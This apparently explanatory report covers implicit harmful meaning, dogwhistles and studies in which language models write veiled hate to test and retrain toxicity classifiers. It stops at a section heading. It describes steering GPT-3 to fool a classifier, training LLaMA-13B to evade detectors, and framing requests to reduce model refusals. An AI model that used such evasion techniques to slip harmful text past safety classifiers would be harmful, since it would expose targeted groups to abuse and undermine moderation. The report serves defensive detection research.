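# How language models produce and recognise implicit harmful meanings, and what this means for safe generation

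## What an implicit harmful meaning is

An implicit harmful meaning is a demeaning, threatening or otherwise harmful message that readers infer from a text whose words are not themselves offensive. Machine-learning researchers usually call such a message implicit toxicity when it appears in a statement or a chatbot's reply, and implicit hate speech when it attacks people because of their religion, ethnicity or other group membership. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, including veiled insults. Companies also use these models to screen what people and chatbots write. This report examines whether a model that can write a veiled insult can also recognise one, and whether that makes a chatbot safer.

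Suppose the parents at a school are organising a cake sale, and one of them writes to the group: "Perhaps the dads could bring the paper plates." Every word is polite. Most readers will still gather that the writer thinks fathers can't bake. To get there they have to know that cakes are what counts at a cake sale, that buying plates takes no skill, and that there is an old stereotype about men in kitchens. They also have to assume that the writer knows all this and expects the group to know it. Take some of that knowledge away and the insult goes with it: if the fathers had offered to bring plates the day before, the same sentence is a reminder. (The example is mild on purpose. Put a religious minority in place of the fathers and something worse in place of the plates, and the construction is that of implicit hate speech.)

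### How words come to mean more than they say

The philosopher H. P. Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), imagined two people talking about a friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other answers that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With that last remark, the speaker said, in Grice's narrow sense of the word, only that the friend has not been to prison. The speaker implied something else, perhaps that the friend is the sort to give in to temptation or that his colleagues are crooks. Grice called the implied part an implicature.

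Grice thought hearers can recover an implied meaning because talk is normally a joint effort. Speakers follow a Cooperative Principle (roughly, contribute what the conversation needs at this point), which Grice divided into maxims: give enough information and not too much, don't say what you believe is false or have no evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the hearer looks for something the speaker could have meant that would satisfy it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies that she has to work. The reply looks irrelevant until Alan takes it as a no. To infer this, Alan relies on the ordinary meaning of the words, the Cooperative Principle, the context, some background knowledge (work is not a party), and the assumption that Barb shares all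 of this. Philosophers and linguists call this shared information common ground, a term Grice introduced to the field in lectures in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*.

Barb can take the implicature back by adding that she might be able to leave early. Some implied meanings are harder to take back because a particular word carries them. A parent who writes "even the dads baked something" conveys low expectations of the dads through the word "even", and a later sentence can't fully remove that implication.

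Grice's theory has well-known problems. First, it predicts inferences that nobody makes. Hearers usually conclude from "some athletes smoke" that not all athletes do, because a speaker who knew that all of them smoked would have said so. By the same reasoning, hearers should conclude that it is false that several athletes smoke, but nobody does. Second, the obvious falsity of a remark doesn't tell the hearer whether it is irony or metaphor. Third, the theory assumes that speakers are cooperative, which is an odd assumption to make about someone hinting at a threat. If these objections hold, no short rule would let a program derive implied meanings from words, and it would have to learn from examples how people actually speak.

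### Insinuation and deniability

The writer of a veiled insult usually wants readers to understand it but also wants to be able to deny it. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp calls this insinuation in *Just saying, just kidding*. A speaker utters a sentence with a harmless literal meaning, L, to communicate a risky message, Q. When someone objects, the speaker claims to have meant only L. In the cake sale example, L is the suggestion about plates and Q is that fathers can't bake.

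Camp is puzzled that the denial works even when everyone involved knows that the speaker meant Q. Camp argues that the hearer infers Q from the words using local, unspoken assumptions. The speaker can then pretend to have relied on other assumptions that would make the sentence innocent (for example, that the fathers live next to the shop), and the hearer can rarely prove otherwise. A hearer who protests also has to put the insult into words, and the speaker can then reply that only the hearer has said it.

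Philosophers disagree about how far this protection reaches. Fricker held that nobody can ever pin an insinuation on a speaker, because it depends on private intentions. Camp argues that the denial fails once every reasonable reading of the remark includes the objectionable commitment. The test is how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to take the remark, whatever the actual speaker claims to have intended. A standard like this suits chatbots well, because researchers can ask readers whether a reply would reasonably be taken as an insult without first settling the hard question of whether a model intends anything.

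### Dogwhistles

A dogwhistle is an expression that carries a second meaning for an in-group while sounding ordinary to everyone else. The philosopher Jennifer Saul, in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018), separates overt dogwhistles, whose in-group consciously recognises the code, from covert ones, which work on people without their noticing. In the 2003 State of the Union address George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness of the American people. Most listeners heard political filler, while fundamentalist Christians heard a favourite phrase for the power of Christ. That is an overt dogwhistle. (So, harmlessly, is a joke in a children's cartoon about a film that only the parents could know.)

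Saul reports an experiment on covert dogwhistles in which researchers randomly assigned people to one of two versions of a question. One version asked whether they would rather spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on programmes against poverty, and the other changed the phrase to "violent inner city criminals". The answers followed respondents' racial attitudes only when the question included "inner city". Saul argues that the phrase stirs attitudes people already hold without conveying any particular proposition, and that the effect fades once people become aware of it. Covert dogwhistles are therefore a borderline case under the definition at the top of this section, because they affect readers but may contain no message that a reader or a model could report.

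*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) takes from the linguists Henderson and McCready a further distinction between dogwhistles that only signal what kind of person the speaker is and those that also change what the message implies. Bush's phrase may do both, since it could mean "the power of Christ" and could also tell believers that Bush was one of them. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026), a study of how language models handle hints, gives a condition for such messages to succeed. Let A be the set of people the sender wants to reach, which is only part of the audience, and let S be the set of people who understand. The sender succeeds only if S = A, meaning that everyone in A understands and nobody else does.

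Saul points out that speakers can pass on a dogwhistle without knowing it, and presumably a model can too. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that such terms may get into models' training text. The same word can also be coded in one sentence and innocent in the next. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, give the example of "soy", which nearly always refers to a bean product but is occasionally an insult for men the speaker considers effeminate. A list of suspicious words can't distinguish the two uses. Kruk and colleagues also treat detecting that a sentence contains a dogwhistle, identifying the term, and explaining its meaning as separate tasks, because a program may detect a dogwhistle without being able to explain it.

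### The main devices

Writers can express a harmful message in inoffensive words in several ways. The table uses the cake sale example again and orders these devices roughly by how specialised the reader's knowledge needs to be.

| Device | Mild example | What the reader has to bring |
|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical question | "Has anyone ever finished a dad's cake?" | The sense that the writer wants no answer, and the answer |
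| Euphemism | "The dads' cakes are an acquired taste." | Knowledge of what the polite phrase usually stands for |
| Metaphor | "A dad's sponge is a doorstop." | A guess at which property carries over |
| Sarcasm | "Another triumph from the dads." | Knowledge of how the cakes turned out, or of what the writer thinks of them |
| Stereotype stated as fact | "Fathers buy their cakes." | Knowledge that the generalisation belongs to a demeaning picture of the group |
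| Coded term | "I see the plate people are coming." | An earlier meeting with the term |

Sarcasm can be hard to recognise without knowing the situation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a truck driver in a blizzard tells a dispatcher in sunny Denver that the weather is lovely. A dispatcher with no other information about the road could easily believe it. A stereotype stated as fact is a different case, because the writer asserts it outright and readers must judge for themselves that it demeans someone.

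Mendelsohn and colleagues distinguish coded terms that rest on a stereotype, which an outsider might guess, from those linked to the group arbitrarily or by sound, which people often use to get past content moderation. General knowledge isn't enough to work out an arbitrary code. A model must have encountered the code or an explanation of it, and in-groups keep inventing new ones.

Sarcasm and metaphor also differ in what the speaker can later deny. According to Camp, a sarcastic speaker can disown even the literal content by saying "just kidding", whereas someone who uses a metaphor has clearly claimed something and can only dispute what the claim was.

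### Ciphers and bias

Readers grasp an implicit meaning by understanding the words in their setting, without a key. A secret message needs a rule for extracting it. If the first letters of ten harmless sentences spell out an insult, for example, a reader who knows the rule can find it without understanding the sentences. Some cases fall between the two. Oxford University Press's *Dogwhistles* (2024) lists the number 88, which neo-Nazis use for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. This is a cipher, but it works as a dogwhistle because 88 passes for an ordinary number and often is one, such as the year somebody graduated.

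Bias in a model is different from implicit harmful meaning. Suppose a chatbot writes a thousand job references and calls women warm and men brilliant somewhat more often than the reverse. Each reference may be kind and fair, and no one could infer an insult from reading just one. The harm appears only when someone counts how often each word is used for women and men across all the references. Tests for implicit harmful meaning judge one text or exchange at a time, so a model can pass them and still be biased.

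### How models learn, and how classifiers catch harm

A language model learns in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, and a computer slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers after each guess to make the right continuation more likely. That text includes insults, hints and sarcasm, as well as people explaining or objecting to them. In post-training, developers train the model on sample answers, and on ratings of its own answers by people or other models, so that it becomes a helpful assistant that turns down some requests. This makes refusals hard to interpret, because a chatbot that declines to write a veiled insult may be unable to write one, or may be able to but have learned to refuse.

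A toxicity classifier is a program that labels or scores a text as harmful or harmless. Developers usually make one by training a model on texts that people have marked as harmful or harmless. The classifier typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs it chooses a threshold above which it flags a text. If most of the harmful training examples contain offensive words, the classifier can do well by relying on those words, and it will then miss harmful texts that don't contain them. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that Perspective API, a commercial classifier, gave hateful sentences much lower scores when dogwhistles replaced the ordinary names of groups. A chatbot can do the same job as a classifier if someone asks it whether a text is harmful.

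Three measures describe how well a classifier does. Recall is the share of truly harmful texts that it flags. The miss rate is the share of truly harmful texts that it passes as harmless, which is one minus recall; some papers call this the attack success rate. A false alarm is a harmless text that it flags as harmful. Here are invented counts for a thousand messages:

| Messages | Flagged | Passed | Total |
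|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Implicitly harmful | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The classifier catches 60 of the 100 harmful messages, a recall of 60% and a miss rate of 40%. For the implicitly harmful messages alone, recall is 24% and the miss rate is 76%, so overall recall can hide how poorly a classifier detects implicit harm. The classifier also wrongly flags 45 harmless messages, which are 5% of the harmless messages but 43% of everything it flags. Lowering the threshold would raise recall but add false alarms, and a classifier that flagged every message would be useless despite its perfect recall.

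All of these numbers depend on someone's judgement about which texts are harmful, and readers disagree. In an example from Oxford University Press, some people immediately saw a London mural as full of anti-Jewish imagery, while many others in Britain did not recognise it even after someone pointed it out.

### Four claims to test

The opening question runs together several claims that could be true or false separately:

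1. **Models can write implicit harmful meanings.** To test this, researchers obtain texts from a model, ask human readers whether the texts are harmful, and check whether classifiers miss them.
2. **Models can recognise such meanings.** Here the model judges texts that people have already labelled. Recall means little unless the study also counts false alarms.
3. **The two abilities go together.** This needs both measurements on the same models. Better still is an experiment that improves one ability and looks for a change in the other.
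4. **The abilities can be used to make output safe and still varied.** Harm has to fall while the answers keep their range of wording, content, dialect and viewpoint. A chatbot that gives everybody the same bland reply would be safe and would fail this test.

Research on harmless hints suggests that language models that are good at writing implicit meanings may not be equally good at recognising them, although the two skills more or less go together in people. Ahuja and colleagues had seven models, most of them from 2025, play a game in which one player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players find it. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model from Google, was the best at giving clues and the second worst at guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best at guessing and the third worst at giving clues. About three quarters of its clues were so plain that everyone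 solved them.

The game is a poor guide to whether models can write veiled insults, though, because a clue fails if every player understands it. A dogwhistle also fails if everyone understands it, but most implicit harm does not. The remark about the paper plates is still a veiled insult even if every parent in the group understands it.

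## Experiments in which models write implicitly harmful text and detectors learn from it

Two research groups had language models write veiled insults on a large scale in 2022 and 2023, and a third built a much larger collection of hateful text in 2026. All three then trained classifiers on the results, hoping the classifiers would get better at catching such text.

Results from these studies are easy to overinterpret. A high miss rate means less if the researchers kept only texts that a classifier had already missed. It also means little if nobody checked that the texts were harmful, since a classifier is correct to pass a harmless text. A classifier that does well after retraining may have learned only one model's phrasing, which would not help it detect harmful text written by another model or a person.

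### What GPT-3 wrote about thirteen groups

Toxicity classifiers in 2022 tended to flag harmless sentences that mentioned a minority and to miss demeaning ones that contained no rude words. Their training data encouraged this. In one earlier collection of social media posts, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic, so a classifier could score well by flagging every mention. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) tried to stop classifiers from learning this association by building a collection with about as many harmless statements as harmful ones for each of 13 groups, among them Muslims, women and people with physical disabilities. The researchers prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with sentences from the web and collected the similar statements it wrote. The collection contains 274,186 statements, 98.2% of which have no swear word or slur.

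Three raters judged each of 792 statements. For 90.5% of the statements, most raters thought the author was human. The raters also scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and by these scores 30.2% of the statements were harmful and another 4% were borderline. The scores did not differ significantly when raters imagined a person rather than a machine as the author. So GPT-3 could write implicit hate speech that readers found hateful and usually thought a person had written.

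It did not do so reliably, though. Hartvigsen and colleagues labelled each statement by the examples that had prompted it: if GPT-3 had seen hateful examples, the new statement counted as toxic. They then had people rate another 8,960 statements. Of the supposedly toxic ones that GPT-3 wrote without further steering, people found only 57.9% toxic. The harmless labels held up much better, at 90%. (The paper's headline figure of 94.5% is a different thing. It is the share of statements already rated toxic that raters also considered hate speech.)

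Some of the raters' verdicts were probably wrong too. They said that a thank-you message to an online movement known for misogyny was harmless, probably because they didn't recognise the movement's name. The dogwhistle problem therefore also affects the raters, whose judgement is supposed to settle whether a text is harmful.

Only 14,174 statements, about 5% of the collection, came from a procedure that steered GPT-3 towards text a classifier would misjudge. The classifier, a version of HateBERT (a small language model adapted for detecting abuse), missed 59.0% of the toxic statements among these and 26.9% of the toxic statements in the rest. The lower figure is the better guide to how often the classifier misses toxic text that GPT-3 writes without such steering.

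Steering a model to fool a classifier can also yield fewer harmful examples, because harmless text gets past a harm detector too. When Hartvigsen and colleagues ran the same hateful prompts with and without steering, people found 40.3% of the steered statements toxic, compared with 67.7% of the ordinary ones. In the larger sample, the steered statements were toxic more often than the ordinary ones (66.9% against 57.9%), but the two kinds came from different prompts.

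### Replies that five classifiers missed

A year later, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, studied conversation rather than single statements. They took 311 remarks that paid workers had used to provoke chatbots, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, for replies that implied something toxic without using openly toxic words. Three annotators, all students of English, judged each reply and found 56.9% toxic, or fewer than 200 replies.

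About a third of the toxic replies insulted the user, and another third expressed prejudice about a group. About 22% endorsed something nasty the user had said, and the rest gave slanted opinions on sensitive topics. So only about a third of the toxic replies were implicit hate speech, and the others were implicitly toxic in a broader sense.

Wen and colleagues tested five classifiers on the toxic replies. Two were commercial services, Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation. Another two were versions of RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, one trained on ToxiGen and the other on conversations with provoked chatbots. The fifth was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model prompted to classify the replies. The table gives miss rates in per cent, with four older collections for comparison.

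| Source of the toxic text | Perspective API | OpenAI Moderation | RoBERTa, trained on ToxiGen | RoBERTa, trained on chatbot conversations | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly offensive tweets | 14.1 | 73.2 | 14.4 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| Implicitly hateful tweets (Latent Hatred) | 72.9 | 74.6 | 42.1 | 16.1 | 11.4 |
| GPT-3 statements from ToxiGen | 72.3 | 67.9 | 34.0 | 20.9 | 9.2 |
| Conversations with provoked chatbots | 76.8 | 82.1 | 55.3 | 24.9 | 26.3 |
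| GPT-3.5-turbo, on request | 96.7 | 96.7 | 75.1 | 64.1 | 58.5 |
| LLaMA-13B, after further training | 99.6 | 97.8 | 82.5 | 90.2 | 62.9 |

The two commercial services already missed most of the older implicit text, so their performance could not drop much further. The drop was larger for text-davinci-003, which missed about a tenth of the older implicit hate but well over half of GPT-3.5-turbo's toxic replies. Nobody had picked these replies for fooling a classifier, and people had confirmed that they were toxic, so the result avoids two common problems.

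The conversational form may still account for some of the gap. Unlike a lone tweet, a reply can take its meaning from the remark it answers, and the older chatbot conversations were also harder to classify than the tweets. The table also doesn't report false alarms, so readers can't tell whether a classifier can't recognise hints or has a high threshold for flagging text.

For the last row of the table, Wen and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, first to imitate GPT-3.5-turbo's replies and then to make its own replies more implicit and harder for one of the five classifiers to catch. That classifier's miss rate rose from 64.3% to 90.2% in the second stage. The other four also missed more, though text-davinci-003's miss rate rose by less than five points. The 90.2% shows how often a known filter can fail when someone trains a model to beat it, but it doesn't measure how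 often an ordinary chatbot would get past it.

The second stage also made the replies more alike, as the share of four-word sequences that were distinct fell from 91% to 85%. LLaMA versions with more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) had higher miss rates. In a hand check on 50 remarks, the 13-billion-parameter version combined 1.4 devices per reply on average, while a version a tenth of that size used 0.9 and relied heavily on sarcasm. Wen and colleagues conjecture that bigger models pick up more figures of speech and more background knowledge in pretraining. That would fit Grice's account of how people work out implied meanings, but 50 remarks and two models are too few to establish it.

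### GPT-3.5-turbo as a judge of its own hints

Wen and colleagues also used GPT-3.5-turbo to label replies, and in a preliminary test it detected 68.8% of its own implicitly toxic ones. The best of the five classifiers in the table detected 41.5%. This may suggest that a model that can write implicitly toxic text can also recognise it.

There are several reasons not to rely on this number. Wen and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to look for implied toxicity and mentioned devices such as euphemism and sarcasm, but they asked text-davinci-003 only whether the reply was toxic. Some of the difference may therefore come from the instructions. They also don't report a false positive rate for the test or compare GPT-3.5-turbo's recall on its own replies with its recall on replies from other sources. Even a real advantage could therefore mean that GPT-3.5-turbo was better at detecting toxicity in general.

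A detection rate of 68.8% also means that the model missed almost a third of the replies it had generated on request. When the researchers checked its labels by hand, they found that nearly 30% of the replies it had labelled non-toxic were implicitly toxic.

In a few cases that all five classifiers had missed, text-davinci-003 gave the right answer after the researchers explained how the text hinted at its harmful meaning. This suggests that the model could follow the inference but had not made it unprompted. However, this was only a case study, and the researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the explanations.

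### Retraining, and the problem of the new writer

If classifiers miss implicitly harmful text because their training data contained too little of it, adding generated examples should help. Hartvigsen and colleagues further trained two existing classifiers on statements they had generated with GPT-3 and measured the change in area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

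HateBERT's scores rose from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.47 to 0.66 on three collections that did not come from GPT-3 and that Hartvigsen and colleagues treat as human-written. The other classifier gained between 0.05 and 0.09. These improvements are real, and rather surprising given how many of the toxic labels were wrong, but they start from scores close to chance. On held-out GPT-3 statements, the same training raised HateBERT's score from 0.57 to 0.96, about twice its largest gain on the other three collections. Much of what it learned therefore seems specific to the GPT-3 collection.

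Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate two sets of statements about the same 13 groups, changing only the procedure for choosing the words. One set was generated ordinarily, and the other was steered against a classifier. When they trained HateBERT only on ordinary statements, it scored 0.95 on other ordinary statements and 0.80 on steered ones. When they trained it on steered statements, it scored 1.00 on steered statements and 0.80 on ordinary ones.

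In a harsher test, shown in the table of miss rates above, the RoBERTa classifier trained on ToxiGen missed three quarters of the toxic replies generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. ToxiGen is a very large collection of implicit hate generated by GPT-3, an earlier model from the same company. The model that generated the text isn't the only thing that changed, since most of the GPT-3.5-turbo replies weren't about minorities. Still, anyone who installed the classifier in 2022 to detect veiled toxicity in general would have found it inadequate within a year.

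Wen and colleagues did the same with their own material. They took 4,000 replies labelled by people, half from GPT-3.5-turbo and half from the trained LLaMA, and added them to the older chatbot conversations used to train a small RoBERTa classifier. This raised the classifier's recall from 35.9% to 82.3% on GPT-3.5-turbo's toxic replies and from 9.8% to 78.7% on LLaMA's.

A version trained without any of LLaMA's replies still caught 71.6% of them. But LLaMA had learned the task by imitating GPT-3.5-turbo, whose replies the classifier had trained on, so a model from a different company, or a person, would have been a better test of how it handles a new writer. The retrained classifier also caught slightly more of the toxic text in the older conversations (78.2% against 75.2%). All of these figures measure recall, and without false-alarm rates there is no way to tell whether the classifier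 got better at recognising hints or flagged more of everything.

### Eight writers instead of one

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the new-writer problem most directly. The researchers had eight models write short monologues about 34 identity groups, each in the voice of an imagined speaker. They based some speakers on a general collection of character sketches and others on hateful posts from the message board 4chan. Some of the models are trained to refuse such requests, and the researchers framed theirs in a way that reduced refusals. The share of requests that yielded usable text still ranged from 12% to 99% across models. The researchers collected 791,283 labelled samples in total.

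Most of these samples are harmless. Requests for favourable opinions were as common as requests for hostile ones, and only 13.9% of the samples were labelled "hate". Zhang and colleagues drew a training set of 67,452 texts from the full collection, with equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful texts spread almost evenly over the groups.

They report results as F1, a score that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged texts that are truly harmful):

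F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the previous section's invented example of a thousand messages, the classifier flagged 105 messages, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 57%, its recall is 60%, and its F1 is 58.5%. A classifier that flagged all thousand would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 10% and its F1 would be 18%. F1 is therefore a better check on indiscriminate flagging than recall alone, but it depends on the share of harmful messages in the test. If half the messages had been harmful, flagging everything would have given an F1 of 67%.

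Training on the new data raised the average F1 of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, from 70.7% to 78.4% across four benchmarks, with gains of between seven and just over eight points on each. People wrote three of the benchmarks, and six other models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, wrote the fourth, HateBenchSet. Taken alone, these results suggest that the training improves detection of text from new writers, both human and model.

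The results differ for detectors already trained on other datasets of toxic or hateful text. The table's figures for human writing are averages of the scores that Zhang and colleagues report for the three human-written benchmarks.

| Detector | F1 on machine-written hate, before and after | Average F1 on human-written hate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 → 85.8 | 68.2 → 75.9 |
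| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 → 86.8 | 69.6 → 71.6 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 → 87.1 | 69.1 → 69.8 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 → 87.8 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 → 87.1 | 77.1 → 76.3 |

All five detectors got better at catching hate written by models whose text they had not trained on, which is the best evidence in these studies that a detector can work on a new model's output. On human writing, the four specialised detectors' scores barely changed, and the strongest of the four got slightly worse. The paper's overall averages rise for all four, but for the last two the rise comes entirely from the machine-written benchmark.

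Unlike the other detectors, Llama improved on human writing. Before the training it had only a general idea of what hate speech is, so much of its gain may have come from learning how hate speech is labelled in these benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that training it on as few as 540 generated examples about six newer topics, such as vaccines and the war in Ukraine, raised its score from 61.0% to 76.7% on a benchmark about those topics. If learning the labelling explains the gain, ordinary human-written examples might have helped Llama as much. Training it on an equal number of them would show whether they do.

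Variety clearly mattered. Holding the number of examples at 10,000, Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3, another small model, on different mixtures. One writer and five groups gave an average F1 of 72.4%. Widening this to 34 groups gave 74.7%, and keeping five groups but using all eight writers gave 76.4%. That is almost exactly what 51,000 examples from a single writer achieved with all 34 groups (76.5%). (The paper's running text gives somewhat different figures for the 10,000-example runs, in the same order.)

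A likely explanation is that a detector trained on only one model's hate speech can rely on phrases that model uses often, and eight models have fewer such phrases in common. The effect is inconsistent, though, as a run with eight models, ten groups and 20,000 examples reached only 74.3%.

### Whether PersonaHate is about implicit hate at all

Zhang and colleagues wanted their imagined speakers to produce veiled prejudice, among other things. But they scored the benchmarks only as hate or non-hate, so we can't tell from the results whether the detectors caught more veiled prejudice or just more open abuse.

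The harmful posts in two of the three human-written benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used may be mostly open abuse. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, searched several well-known collections, including these two, for 1,800 offensive terms. Only 14% and 20.8% of the harmful posts in the two benchmarks contained none of the terms. The proportions may be higher in the PersonaHate tests, which leave out posts that are merely offensive. A detector could improve by eight points on such material by catching more open abuse, without recognising any more veiled insults.

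The labels raise a related doubt. Six automatic judges voted on each sample, which was labelled as hate if at least four of them voted that way. Four of the judges were also among the eight models that wrote the samples. Zhang and colleagues checked the judges' labels on 400 samples against the majority view of three people and found 87% agreement. Agreement was 98.2% on the 281 samples where the three people were unanimous. On the other 119, the reported figures imply that the judges agreed with the human majority only 72 times, or 61%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

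A further 87,602 samples received two or three votes for hate and count as non-hate. Because readers tend to disagree about hints, some of these samples may well be implicit hate speech, which a detector then learns to label as non-hate.

### Tests on human-written implicit hate

Almohaimeed and colleagues had Llama-3 70B rewrite about 51,000 openly harmful posts so that the harm was only implied. They then trained a small BERT classifier on the new versions, either alongside the originals or in place of them, but it failed to learn in both cases. The researchers think many of the rewritten posts were so veiled that people would also have struggled to recognise the harm, and that a small model was unlikely to manage it.

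They got better results with a more selective method. Using a set of 500 carefully checked texts, they looked for the training posts that seemed to be causing the classifier's mistakes, had GPT-4o correct the labels of those posts, and added veiled versions of only those posts. When they trained the classifier on HateXplain, one of the human-written benchmarks from the PersonaHate tests, average recall on three sets of human-written implicit hate rose from 57.5% to 73.5%. Correcting the labels alone had already raised it to 70.6%, so the generated text added about three points.

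With the other three training collections, simply deleting the suspect posts gave the best average recall. The 12.9-point rise in F1 that Almohaimeed and colleagues report in their abstract matches one of these deletion runs, which used no generated text.

Even the recall figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because recall doesn't count false alarms on innocent posts. Almohaimeed and colleagues prefer recall because the classifiers had learned to flag harm of every kind, while the test sets count flagging open hate as an error. With HateXplain, the average F1 rose only from 54.7% to 56.6%.

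An approach that needs fewer resources is to vary existing posts automatically, by swapping in synonyms, adding typing errors or paraphrasing. Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, did this for five neural language models of different sizes. On a collection of implicitly hateful tweets, the accuracy of all five fell, in the worst case from 69.4% to 55.1%. For three of them, though, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless tweets rose, probably because they caught more of the hateful tweets, the rarer class, while also raising more false alarms. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

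The least encouraging result comes from a related task, rewriting rude sentences politely. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) found that models trained for this task on generated toxic text did up to 30% worse than models trained on toxic text written by people. The researchers attributed the gap to vocabulary, because the generators repeated the same few insults. Implicit harm doesn't rely on insulting words, so the finding may not apply to hints. But a lack of variety also held back the single-writer detectors in the PersonaHate experiments, and a model could overuse an innuendo just as easily as a swear word.

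There is decent evidence that training on generated examples helps detectors catch harmful text written by other models, but only weak evidence that it helps them catch harmful text written by people. The evidence is weakest for implicit hate written by people, where the only sizeable improvements since 2025 came mostly from cleaning up the labels.

### Whether the benefit exceeds the risk

Each of these groups taught or induced models to write hateful or toxic text and published much of its work. Hartvigsen and colleagues accept that others could misuse their methods to spread hate speech, but say that ignoring the possibility won't make it go away. Wen and colleagues acknowledge the same danger but conclude that their work "creates more value than risks". Zhang and colleagues argue that the models they used are already available to everyone, but admit that a convenient package may lead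 to more misuse. They are releasing only part of the training data, with terms of use.

The argument from availability is fairly strong for the texts themselves. Excluding labelling, generating the PersonaHate texts cost about $120 in fees for the commercial models and took about 40 hours on a graphics processor for the open ones, so somebody who wants hateful text in bulk doesn't need the researchers' copy. The argument is less persuasive for methods, because working out what succeeds takes skill and time, and a published method saves an imitator both.

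None of the three groups measured the harms, so "more value than risks" is a judgement rather than a result. The risks also arrive sooner than the benefits. People can use a method for evading classifiers as soon as they read about it, but the defence works only after operators retrain their classifiers, which they may have to do again for the next model.

The riskiest part of Wen and colleagues' experiment was training LLaMA to escape detection. Adding LLaMA's replies to the detector's retraining data raised recall from 80.1% to 82.3% on GPT-3.5-turbo's replies and from 71.6% to 78.7% on LLaMA's own. Nearly all of the defensive benefit therefore came from replies that GPT-3.5-turbo had written on request and people had labelled. The evasion training mainly gave some protection against a model trained in the same way. That protection is useful if attackers are likely to train such a model,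 but its narrow scope could justify sharing the labelled replies with people who build classifiers while withholding the training method.

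## Experiments in which models recognise implicit harm

Researchers have tested how well language models recognise veiled hate, metaphors and coded terms, mostly without retraining the models first. Scores range from above 90% to below 5%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the tasks.

### Latent Hatred and its labels

Several of these tests use tweets that ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues published in *Latent Hatred* (2021). *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) describes the collection as 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups. About 62% are labelled "not hateful", 33% "implicit hate" and 5% "explicit hate". The implicitly hateful tweets are further labelled as incitement to violence, inferiority, irony, stereotyping, threats, or white grievance (roughly, the complaint that white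 people are the real victims). These finer labels overlap because irony is a way of saying something, so an ironic threat could go under either irony or threats.

A detector's score on such a collection depends on how reliable the labels are. Researchers usually measure agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose half the texts are truly hateful and each annotator independently mislabels one text in ten. Both are right on 81% of the texts and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. Chance agreement is 50%, which gives a κ of 0.64. A flawless detector would score only 90% against either annotator's labels, and about 97% against the majority view of three such annotators.

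In practice, annotators' mistakes are correlated. If none of them knows a coded term, they will all agree that the text is harmless, and a detector that recognises the term will be marked wrong.

Annotators agree fairly well, but far from perfectly, on related judgements. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, had three experienced moderators sort comments from four collections by the kind of knowledge a reader needs. Their agreement, measured with a version of κ for three annotators, was between 0.62 and 0.70. Brook and Markov found several tweets in Latent Hatred whose labels looked wrong or that allowed more than one valid reading. They also cite an earlier study of another collection, in which annotators labelled 18% of posts abusive without the surrounding conversation, but only 10% of the same posts when they could see it.

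A detector can gain a few points on Latent Hatred by learning its annotators' habits. Brook and Markov compared Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model from Google, with a small classifier that they had trained on four fifths of the tweets. Both reached an F1 of 0.65 for hateful tweets. When the task was to choose among the finer labels, the small classifier averaged 0.51 and Gemini only 0.26. The small classifier had probably learned how these annotators applied the finer labels, since it is unlikely to be twice as good as Gemini at recognising irony.

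The F1 of 0.65 isn't comparable with the much higher recall that Wen and colleagues found for text-davinci-003 on the same collection, because false alarms lower F1 but not recall.

### Metaphors, alone and in conversation

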